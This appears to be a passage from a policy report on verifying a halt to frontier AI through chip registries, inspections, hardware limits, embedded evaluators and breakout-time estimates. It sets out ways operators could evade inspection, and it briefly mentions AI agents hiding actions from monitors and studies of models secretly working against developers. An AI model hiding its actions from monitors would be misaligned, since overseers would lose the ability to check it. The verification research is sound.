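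The limits held for well over a decade, partly because the signatories wanted to save money, but they also shifted competition to other kinds of ship. The treaty restricted the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies built many cruisers close to the permitted maximum of 10,000 tons. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruiser fleets in 1930. The United States and Japan also completed some of their unfinished capital ships as aircraft carriers, which became more important than battleships in the next war. Developers who could not train larger models would have a similar incentive to work on post-training and better methods.

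Japan came to resent its smaller allowance. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. A battleship took several years to build, so the other navies had time to respond. An AI agreement would allow much less time, unless the departing state kept its chips switched off throughout its year of notice.

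## Verifying that capability work has stopped

The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Navies watched one another's shipyards, and a battleship under construction is hard to hide. A government would learn much less by watching an AI programme from outside, because a data centre training a prohibited model looks almost the same as one serving customers. A halt would therefore need verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping a commitment. Parts of such a system exist in late 2026, but nobody has combined them to check a halt.

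### Three claims behind a halt

A government that says it has halted frontier AI is making three claims:

- No large training run is under way on the chips it has declared.
- It has no hidden chips.
- No person or AI agent is doing prohibited research.

Inspectors can check for training runs by closely examining equipment whose location they know, but chips may also be hidden. Finding every declared chip in its place shows that the declaration is accurate, but not that it is complete, so evidence of hidden chips has to come from elsewhere, such as factory records, electricity use or spies.

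Prohibited research is the hardest to rule out because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a few chips. The same experiment could also improve a permitted medical model, so inspectors would have to judge what it was for.

AI agents make it harder to verify that capability work has stopped. An agent that writes training code uses the same chips and software as one that writes code for a bank, and only its transcripts show the difference. Unlike human researchers, agents leave a written record of most of what they do. But reading those records would expose many of a developer's secrets, and agents may be able to hide some of their actions, as the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring showed.

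### Finding the chips

Inspectors can test a chip registry, such as the MIRI draft requires, against the manufacturers' sales records:

unaccounted for = received − re-exported − scrapped − registered.

Suppose a country has received 5,000,000 chips, re-exported 200,000, scrapped 300,000 and registered 4,450,000. That leaves 50,000 chips, only 1% of the total, unaccounted for. The gap might be a bookkeeping error, or the missing chips could be in 50 illegal clusters, since about 1,000 H100s can reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month.

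Accounting for AI chips works best for new ones, because TSMC makes most of them and three companies make nearly all the fast memory they need. It works less well for chips already sold. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China also makes some of its own, and outsiders could count those only with its help.

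Timing a registered chip's reply to a coded signal could also show roughly where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the sender. An owner could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and using it to reply from another machine. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025.

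Satellites and power records can reveal undeclared sites. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large data centres from permits and satellite images of their cooling equipment. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, as much as 110,000 American homes, and needs power lines and cooling to match. A cluster of 1,000 draws 1.4 megawatts and could sit inside an ordinary factory. Owners can also make detection harder by generating their own power or spreading chips over many buildings.

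Scher and colleagues would therefore combine these methods with intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Each method makes hiding harder, but none can show that a country has no small clusters left.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors at a data centre can compare serial numbers with the registry, trace the cables and measure the chips' power use. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. During inference, power use usually follows customer demand instead. But an operator can smooth out the swings from training with batteries or dummy calculations.

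Reinforcement learning further blurs the difference between training and inference. The model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which is inference, and updates its weights only now and then. Power readings alone might not show that the model is being trained.

Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, members of the agreement would develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer visits.

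Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the links between chips. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) proposed chips that can communicate quickly only with a fixed group of others. To train the largest Llama 3.1 model in the usual way, each group would have to share about 810 gigabytes of changes with other groups after every step (405 billion weights at two bytes each). If groups could send each other only one gigabyte a second, this would take 13.5 minutes per step, or more than 25 years for roughly a million steps. The same limit would hardly affect a chatbot's customers, because its answers are only a few kilobytes.

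Training methods that need less communication can get around a limit on links. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a method in which each group trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes, which reduced communication by a factor of 500. In the example, that cuts 25 years to about 19 days. The paper's models had at most 400 million weights, but Prime Intellect has since trained one with 10 billion on machines spread over three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, enough to need approval under the MIRI draft. To prevent such training, a limit on links would have to be much stricter, and tightening it would eventually interfere with inference too.

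### Re-running samples of the work

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to check training without watching all of it.

1. Each chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory, in a log that its owner cannot alter.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the code, the data and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
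3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs. The developer must produce a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint.
4. Inspectors re-run short stretches of the transcript. Starting from one saved copy of the weights and using the same data, they should arrive at the next.

Shavit combined this with supply-chain monitoring, because the scheme can't detect anything on chips that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors could protect secrets by doing the re-running on computers that both sides trust and that release only the result.

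Sampling can catch fairly small violations. If a fraction *p* of the chips is violating the rules and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s, and its owner secretly uses some of them for a run of 10²⁴ operations.

| Chips in the secret run | Time the run takes | *p* | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
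|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Using fewer chips does not help the owner avoid detection much, because the run takes longer. Inspectors who checked 300 chips every month would have about a 94% chance of catching the 100-chip run before it finished. A short run is easier to miss if inspectors can see only what chips are doing during a visit, since a three-day run would overlap with a monthly visit only about a tenth of the time. The logs preserve evidence between visits, so inspectors can detect a short run after it ends.

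The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they look at. If they recognise only half, *p* is effectively halved, and 299 checks catch the 1,000-chip run 78% of the time instead of 95%. Honest records can also fail the check. If one in a thousand does, a round of 299 has a 26% chance of producing at least one false accusation, which could be serious between the United States and China.

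Honest training records can fail a check because two chips can round the same calculation slightly differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat can exploit. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) showed how to forge training records under an earlier scheme of this type. Later work has made some progress. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests of whether a model really learned from the data its developer declared, and Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got different types of Nvidia chip to reproduce training exactly. The models they tested included GPT-2, with 117 million weights, so the method is still a long way from frontier scale.

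For inference, a company can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer. In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that does this (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). A company using it publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can check the proof in about 17 seconds without seeing the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, while an earlier system took 14.3 hours on the same model.

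Producing a proof with FlashProve still takes at least 72 times as much chip time as producing the answer, so proving every answer would be impractical. Proving one in a thousand, chosen afterwards at random, would add only about 7% to the chip time. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time and hides a model's weights but not its architecture. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use it to check that companies serve only approved models. This check would not detect an approved model being used for prohibited research, or a second model running on other chips.

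### Guarantees built into hardware

Chips could be built to enforce limits, for example by blocking their use in a large training run without a licence. Nvidia's recent AI chips can already issue a signed statement about the software they are running. However, this feature was designed mainly to protect customers from snooping by a data centre's operator, and a government that breaks an agreement would control the data centre and have physical access to its chips. In October 2025, American researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to steal keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, they could also defeat the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips.

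In their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each chip and a small supervising processor inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. If the design worked, it would reveal very little beyond whether the owner had kept the rules. But nobody has shown that such an enclosure can resist a state's engineers, and the millions of chips already in use don't have one.

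### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that chip logs don't record, such as a hidden site or the real purpose of an experiment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on personnel. The other three are security features in the chips and two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips. Baker and colleagues judged that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology still had to be built and tested.

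The sampling formula also gives a rough estimate of how the chance of exposure depends on the number of insiders. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance of exposure is 99% for a project with 500 people and 18% for one with 20. The real odds could be higher or lower because insiders influence one another. AI agents could considerably weaken reliance on insider reports, because they let a small, loyal team do work that once needed hundreds of people.

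Legal protection makes reporting more likely. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI safety staff who report catastrophic risks. An authoritarian government could still punish informants or their families, so an agreement between states would probably need to offer them asylum.

| Method | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Size and location of a country's computing, including military sites | Manufacturers have sales records, but no international registry exists |
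| Satellites and power records | Few, since much is already visible | In use for large sites |
| Inspections | Hardware layout, customers' data and possibly training methods | Possible now, without agreed procedures |
| Limits on links | Almost none | Design proposals |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and weights, unless both sides trust the computer | Demonstrated on small models |
| Hardware guarantees | Little, if the design is secure | Basic features on sale; none proven against a state |
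| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the person knows | Usable now, but dependent on legal protection |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI developers have to resident inspectors. When Amodei promised in September to admit them, he said they should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

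Anthropic softened its position within days. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that in mid-October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customers' data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. METR, unlike the public, could probably see whether Anthropic had started its next pretraining run before January.

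Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs permission to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

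OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described their assignments:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether monitors would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models used only inside the company.
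- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

As thezvi pointed out, none of the assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and a pause is such a commitment. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it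 expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

These rules would seriously weaken checks on a halt, because an employee with something to report is unlikely to be on the approved list. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The stated reason was apparently improper sharing of information with an outside partner. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may discourage others from speaking. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

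Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. Unlike banks, however, AI developers can choose their evaluators and send them away. Amodei's proposals of 30 November, reported by WPXI, would narrow that difference by legally requiring embedded evaluators.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before came from a separate review, which began before the embedded programme. METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for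 free.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare how fast the company's scores, including those for unreleased models, rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also examined computing use, staff numbers, improvements in training efficiency and spending on agents, and held about 15 interviews. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

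METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. One person's productivity is not the same as a company's. Bot Mutiny reported that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

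Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, and inspectors of a halt would face it too, since a detailed public report on prohibited research would teach people how to do it.

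The review still showed how much inside access can add to a company's public disclosures. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company, in a private version, called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. After reading both versions, METR concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

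METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. Inspectors who only counted chips and operations would have missed a doubling in the rate of progress. METR detected the doubling with the help of a willing host, and its margin of error was still wide. Inspectors facing a hostile government would have more trouble, particularly if the prohibited research was small in scale.

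### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined but secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, as Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

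American satellites photographed some of the sites, but the pictures could not show whether a plant made vaccines or weapons. In April 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and colleagues (1994) were finally able to show that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

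The first insider to give the West a detailed account was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. If the programme had 30,000 staff for 15 years, that is one such defection in 450,000 person-years. The 1% in the example above would be far too high for a closed society. Staff often knew little beyond their own part of the programme, and most could not travel abroad. An American developer would find secrecy much harder to keep, and a Chinese one would probably fall in between.

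Pasechnik's account led to inspections in January 1991, when American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. They saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts denied having a weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit any non-military biological site, with access to staff and the right to take samples. They left the rules for military sites to later talks.

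American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams made return visits, including to facilities linked to the drug company Pfizer. The visits led to arguments about what inspectors had seen and about commercial secrets. Russia complained that the inspections were one-sided, the three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, and the process had ended by about 1996. Russia never opened its main military biological institutes to the inspectors.

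Inspectors learned much more in South Africa than in Russia, because South Africa's government had given up its nuclear weapons and wanted to prove it. Russia's civilian leaders had admitted to the biological weapons programme, but its military had little interest in cooperating. An AI agreement that opened commercial data centres and postponed a decision on military ones would likewise leave military sites uninspected.

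## Chips, data centres and model weights after a halt

Russia's main military biological institutes stayed closed to inspectors, so outsiders could not judge how quickly weapons work there might restart. A halt to frontier AI would raise the same question about its chips, data centres and model weights, which their owners could repurpose, store or destroy. That choice would affect the cost of the halt and how much warning other countries would get if it ended.

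### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a stopped programme would need to produce a prohibited result. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran raised that time from two or three months to about a year, because Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium.

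For a training run of *C* operations, the computing alone takes

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u*),

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* is each chip's peak speed and *u* is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. With 100,000 chips, a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% use, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Chips | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
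|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The real breakout time would be longer, because the developer also has to prepare the run and post-train the model. But it would be much shorter if the developer had stopped partway through a run and kept a copy of the partly trained model. If the run was 80% complete, 100,000 chips could finish it in six days. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, a 29-day run would take about one day after three years.

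The answer also depends on which result is prohibited. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask for separate estimates of how long a state would need to build a secret data centre and to manufacture chips in secret. The AI Futures Project, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 under its Plan A, thinks governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a country training AI on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan. Yet if a country had five million chips, the hidden 1.5% would be 75,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 39 days. Both figures can be right because a run of that size would fall far short of producing superintelligence.

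### Uses for the chips

The table compares what might happen to the 100,000 chips. Its last column gives the assumptions behind each figure. The times for rewiring and reinstallation, the speed limit, the factor of 20 and the factory output are invented for illustration.

| What happens to the chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| They serve customers, unaltered | 29 days | The owner switches them to training at once |
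| They serve customers over slow links | 3 months | Replacing the cables takes 60 days |
| They serve customers at a tenth of normal speed | 9.5 months | The owner cannot remove the limit |
| Inference-only chips replace them | 19 months | Training on the new chips is 20 times slower |
| They spend ten years in storage | 4 months | 0.82% fail each year, and reinstalling the rest takes 90 days |
| The owner destroys them, but chip factories keep running | 9 weeks | 10,000 new chips arrive each week and start work immediately |
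| States destroy the chips and the factories | A decade or more | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |

Chip owners would most like to keep serving existing models, because the chips would keep earning money. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) estimates that an H100 on a one-year contract earns about $12,000 a year after running costs, or $1.2 billion for 100,000 of them. A halt would probably reduce these earnings, because the chips that developers now use for research would compete for the same customers.

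The same chips can serve customers or train models, and Anthropic already moves its chips between the two. A rule that permits only inference therefore leaves breakout time short unless somebody alters the hardware or the network. The simplest change is to slow the links between chips, but an owner who had expelled the inspectors could replace the cables. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also allow limits on chips' speed or numerical precision. A speed limit lengthens breakout time in proportion, but it reduces the number of customers the chips can serve by the same factor.

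Chips designed only for inference would avoid that sacrifice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that they could be ready in one to four years. It warns that people could adapt some current inference chips, including Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort, so designers would have to make the new chips deliberately bad at training. Even these chips could do most of the work in reinforcement learning, which is largely inference, while a small number of ordinary chips updated the weights.

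Under the draft agreement, owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger, monitored data centre, but could still use them remotely. Plan A would move chips much further. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes one version in which nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and nearly all Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without regular encrypted permission from the other. The chips would be as fast as before, but a government that wanted to break out of the agreement would first have to defeat the permission system and protect sites far from its own territory.

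**Scientific computing.** Climate models and many other simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do much more slowly than the low-precision arithmetic used in training. An H100 can perform at most about 6.7 × 10¹³ 64-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of its speed in training. Even so, 100,000 H100s would have more than twice the peak speed of El Capitan, the American supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024. Some newer AI chips are far slower at 64-bit arithmetic. Large simulations also need fast links between chips, so a site equipped for them would also be well suited to training.

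### Storage and the value of old chips

Some people expect a long halt to become partly self-enforcing because chips lose value quickly. If factories stopped making new ones, the existing stock would age and breakout would become harder each year.

Rental prices seem to support this. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an Nvidia A100 in 2020, and the chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, according to Zeoli. However, much of that decline comes from competition with newer chips, which would end if production stopped. The old chips would still work and might even become more valuable.

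Chips also last longer than companies assume in their accounts. Google Cloud retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, though they still worked. One American research centre replaced its H100s at a rate of 0.82% a year. At that rate, 92,000 of 100,000 chips would survive a ten-year halt, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 31 days instead of 29. This estimate is optimistic, since it comes from 608 chips observed for 146 days, and older chips may fail faster. But storage should cause less wear than constant use. Cooling equipment and power supplies might need replacing before the chips do.

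The 2026 market shows little sign that chips are losing value quickly. Rents for the H200, a later version of the H100, rose 160% during the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* reported that a used B200, a newer chip, sold in September for 58% more than its launch price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now suggests a useful life of eight years or more instead of four (Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*), though he has an obvious interest in saying so. A halt could end the shortage behind these prices without reducing the chips' computing speed.

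Chip ageing would therefore help enforce a halt only after perhaps a decade, and mainly for chips in constant use. If production continued, an old stockpile would fall behind newer chips, but the newer chips would themselves shorten breakout time.

### Destroying chips, or threatening to

Destruction is the hardest option to reverse, provided inspectors can confirm it. Under the draft agreement, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.

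Destroying chips while the factories keep running achieves surprisingly little. If *r* new chips arrive each second and start work immediately, the time needed for *C* operations is

*t* = √(2*C* / (*r* × *s* × *u*)).

An owner who received 10,000 new chips a week, far below current world output, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about nine weeks. The owner would need a data centre ready for them, but one would be available if the old chips had been removed and the rest of the data centre left in place. The draft agreement therefore lets its council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth.

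Plan A would instead let countries build far more computing power, on condition that they can destroy it. If the deal collapsed, each side would use kill switches to disable the other's new chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Countries would keep the benefits of the chips for as long as the deal lasted.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes recursive self-improvement about five times as fast. A burst of improvement that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, leaving very little time to detect a violation and respond.

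A government might also refuse to carry out the threat of mutual destruction. By 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. Both would also keep older chips in storage, roughly in their pre-deal proportions of 80% and 8%. If the United States cheated and China triggered the mutual destruction, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. China would also lose most of its new industry, because any factories and robots left intact could soon replace the data centres.

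Forethought leans towards freezing chip and data centre construction first, while allowing slow improvements in software. Countries could easily decide to build more later, but would be reluctant to destroy what they had built. The disadvantage is that better software can leak to secret projects.

### Data centres and power contracts

Owners rarely move a rack of chips after installing it, according to the investment newsletter *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Lenders may also prevent a sale. CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, which rent out AI computing, have loan agreements that forbid selling the servers in the ordinary course of business. After a halt, owners would therefore find it easier to rent out the equipment than to sell it piece by piece.

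Data centres can change use. In 2024 Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company, agreed to convert several of its sites into AI data centres for CoreWeave. After a halt, AI data centres could become ordinary cloud facilities, though many ordinary cloud facilities would not need such dense power and cooling.

A data centre owner with a long-term electricity contract can usually try to resell the power. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 1.2 million megawatt-hours a year. If the owner pays $70 per megawatt-hour and resells at $50, the loss is about $25 million a year. That is small compared with the $1.2 billion that the chips might earn, so most owners would not have to keep the chips running because of the power contract alone.

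Leaving a data centre idle with its grid connection intact keeps breakout time short. If a factory or a town takes over the connection, the owner may wait years for another. A government that wanted a lasting halt would therefore have reason to encourage owners to resell their power capacity, even if the chips went into storage.

### Keeping, sealing or deleting weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk. Keeping the model in service preserves its benefits and revenue, but also gives a developer a starting point for further training, and existing models can help with prohibited research.

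Sealing is a compromise. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key among several parties, so that none of them can open the file alone. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key *K* is the starting value of a curve,

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* + *bx*²,

calculated with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Each of five parties receives one point on the curve. Any three can reconstruct the curve and recover *K*, but two learn nothing about it. The United States, China and three other countries could each hold a point, for example. Sealing would also let researchers reopen a model later to study it or repair a fault.

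Sealing or deleting a model's weights doesn't prove that no other copy exists. A developer can destroy a disk in front of inspectors but may still have backups, earlier versions and copies at the cloud companies that serve its customers. Inspectors could interview staff and search the storage records and could still miss a disk in somebody's drawer. Openly released weights cannot be recalled. Sanders and Casar want their proposed department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the department would face this problem.

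Restricting outgoing data would make it harder to take new copies of a model's weights. Plan A would keep connections so slow that sending them out would take decades. For a two-terabyte file to take 25 years, all outgoing traffic would have to stay below about 20 kilobits a second. That limit might suit a closed research site, but a data centre with many customers sends out far more. Inspectors there would have to look for weights hidden in ordinary traffic.

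Deleting the weights also achieves little if the developer keeps the training code and data. With 100,000 chips, it could repeat a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days, plus the time needed to repeat post-training. Some developers would resist deletion. For example, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists.

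### Turning weapons uranium into reactor fuel

The largest conversion of weapons material began with an opinion article in the *New York Times* in October 1991. As the Soviet Union was collapsing, the physicist Thomas Neff proposed that the United States buy uranium from Soviet warheads and use it as reactor fuel. The United States and Russia signed an agreement to do this in February 1993. By the last delivery in December 2013, Russia had converted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into 14,446 tonnes of fuel.

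Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most reactors need less than 5%. Russian plants mixed each kilogram of it with about 28 kilograms of uranium containing 1.5%:

(0.90 + 28 × 0.015) / 29 ≈ 4.6%.

Reversing this would have required an enrichment plant. Russia had several, but the fuel was in America, where it supplied about a tenth of electricity for two decades.

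Russia had more weapons uranium than it needed after the Cold War, and its nuclear industry could barely pay its workers. The agreement earned Russia about $17 billion. Russia also kept more than 600 tonnes of weapons uranium, by outside estimates, so it did not have to give up its nuclear deterrent. The United States removed material that thieves might have stolen and recovered most of the cost by selling the fuel to power companies.

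Payment disputes still interrupted deliveries in the late 1990s. In 1999 the US government paid $325 million for natural uranium that Russia was owed under the agreement but could not sell. Russia did not renew the agreement after 2013 because it wanted to sell fuel on ordinary commercial terms.

Unlike the uranium, AI chips can serve paying customers without any processing, but this also makes their conversion easy to reverse. Replacing training chips with inference-only ones would be closer to diluting the uranium, and a government could offer to buy the old chips as the United States bought the fuel. However, it would have to pay far more for chips in short supply than for a surplus.

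### Fort Detrick after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme and limited further work to defence. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973. The government transferred about 70 acres and some 70 buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the programme's main research centre, to cancer research. The National Cancer Institute opened a centre there in 1972, and its successor still operates on the site. The production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas became a national centre for research on poisons.

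The military gave up less than it might seem when Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons, and the army kept its defensive laboratory. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) explains that officials considered the weapons unreliable and saw little need for them in a country with nuclear weapons. They also feared that American research would help poorer states acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon gained a popular disarmament measure during the Vietnam War, and later a showpiece for his campaign against cancer. Laboratories built to contain dangerous germs were well suited to studying viruses that might cause cancer.

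Frontier developers value what they would have to give up much more highly, so offering new work for their facilities is less likely to persuade them. Some facilities are also hard to convert. The cancer institute took over Building 470 at Fort Detrick, a seven-storey former anthrax plant, in 1988. Nobody found a use for it, partly because people still worried about contamination, and workers demolished it in 2003.

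The conversion did not convince the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. They were wrong, but in 1975 a Senate investigation found that a CIA officer had disobeyed Nixon's order to destroy toxin stocks and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a Washington laboratory.

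## Moving research from capability to safety and science

A visitor to Fort Detrick in the 1970s could see that cancer research had replaced weapons research. It is harder to confirm that a frontier AI developer has redirected its work, because the staff may keep the same chips, software and models, and a single experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. A rule that lets some research continue therefore needs a way to tell capability work from the rest.

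### Three tests and four hard cases

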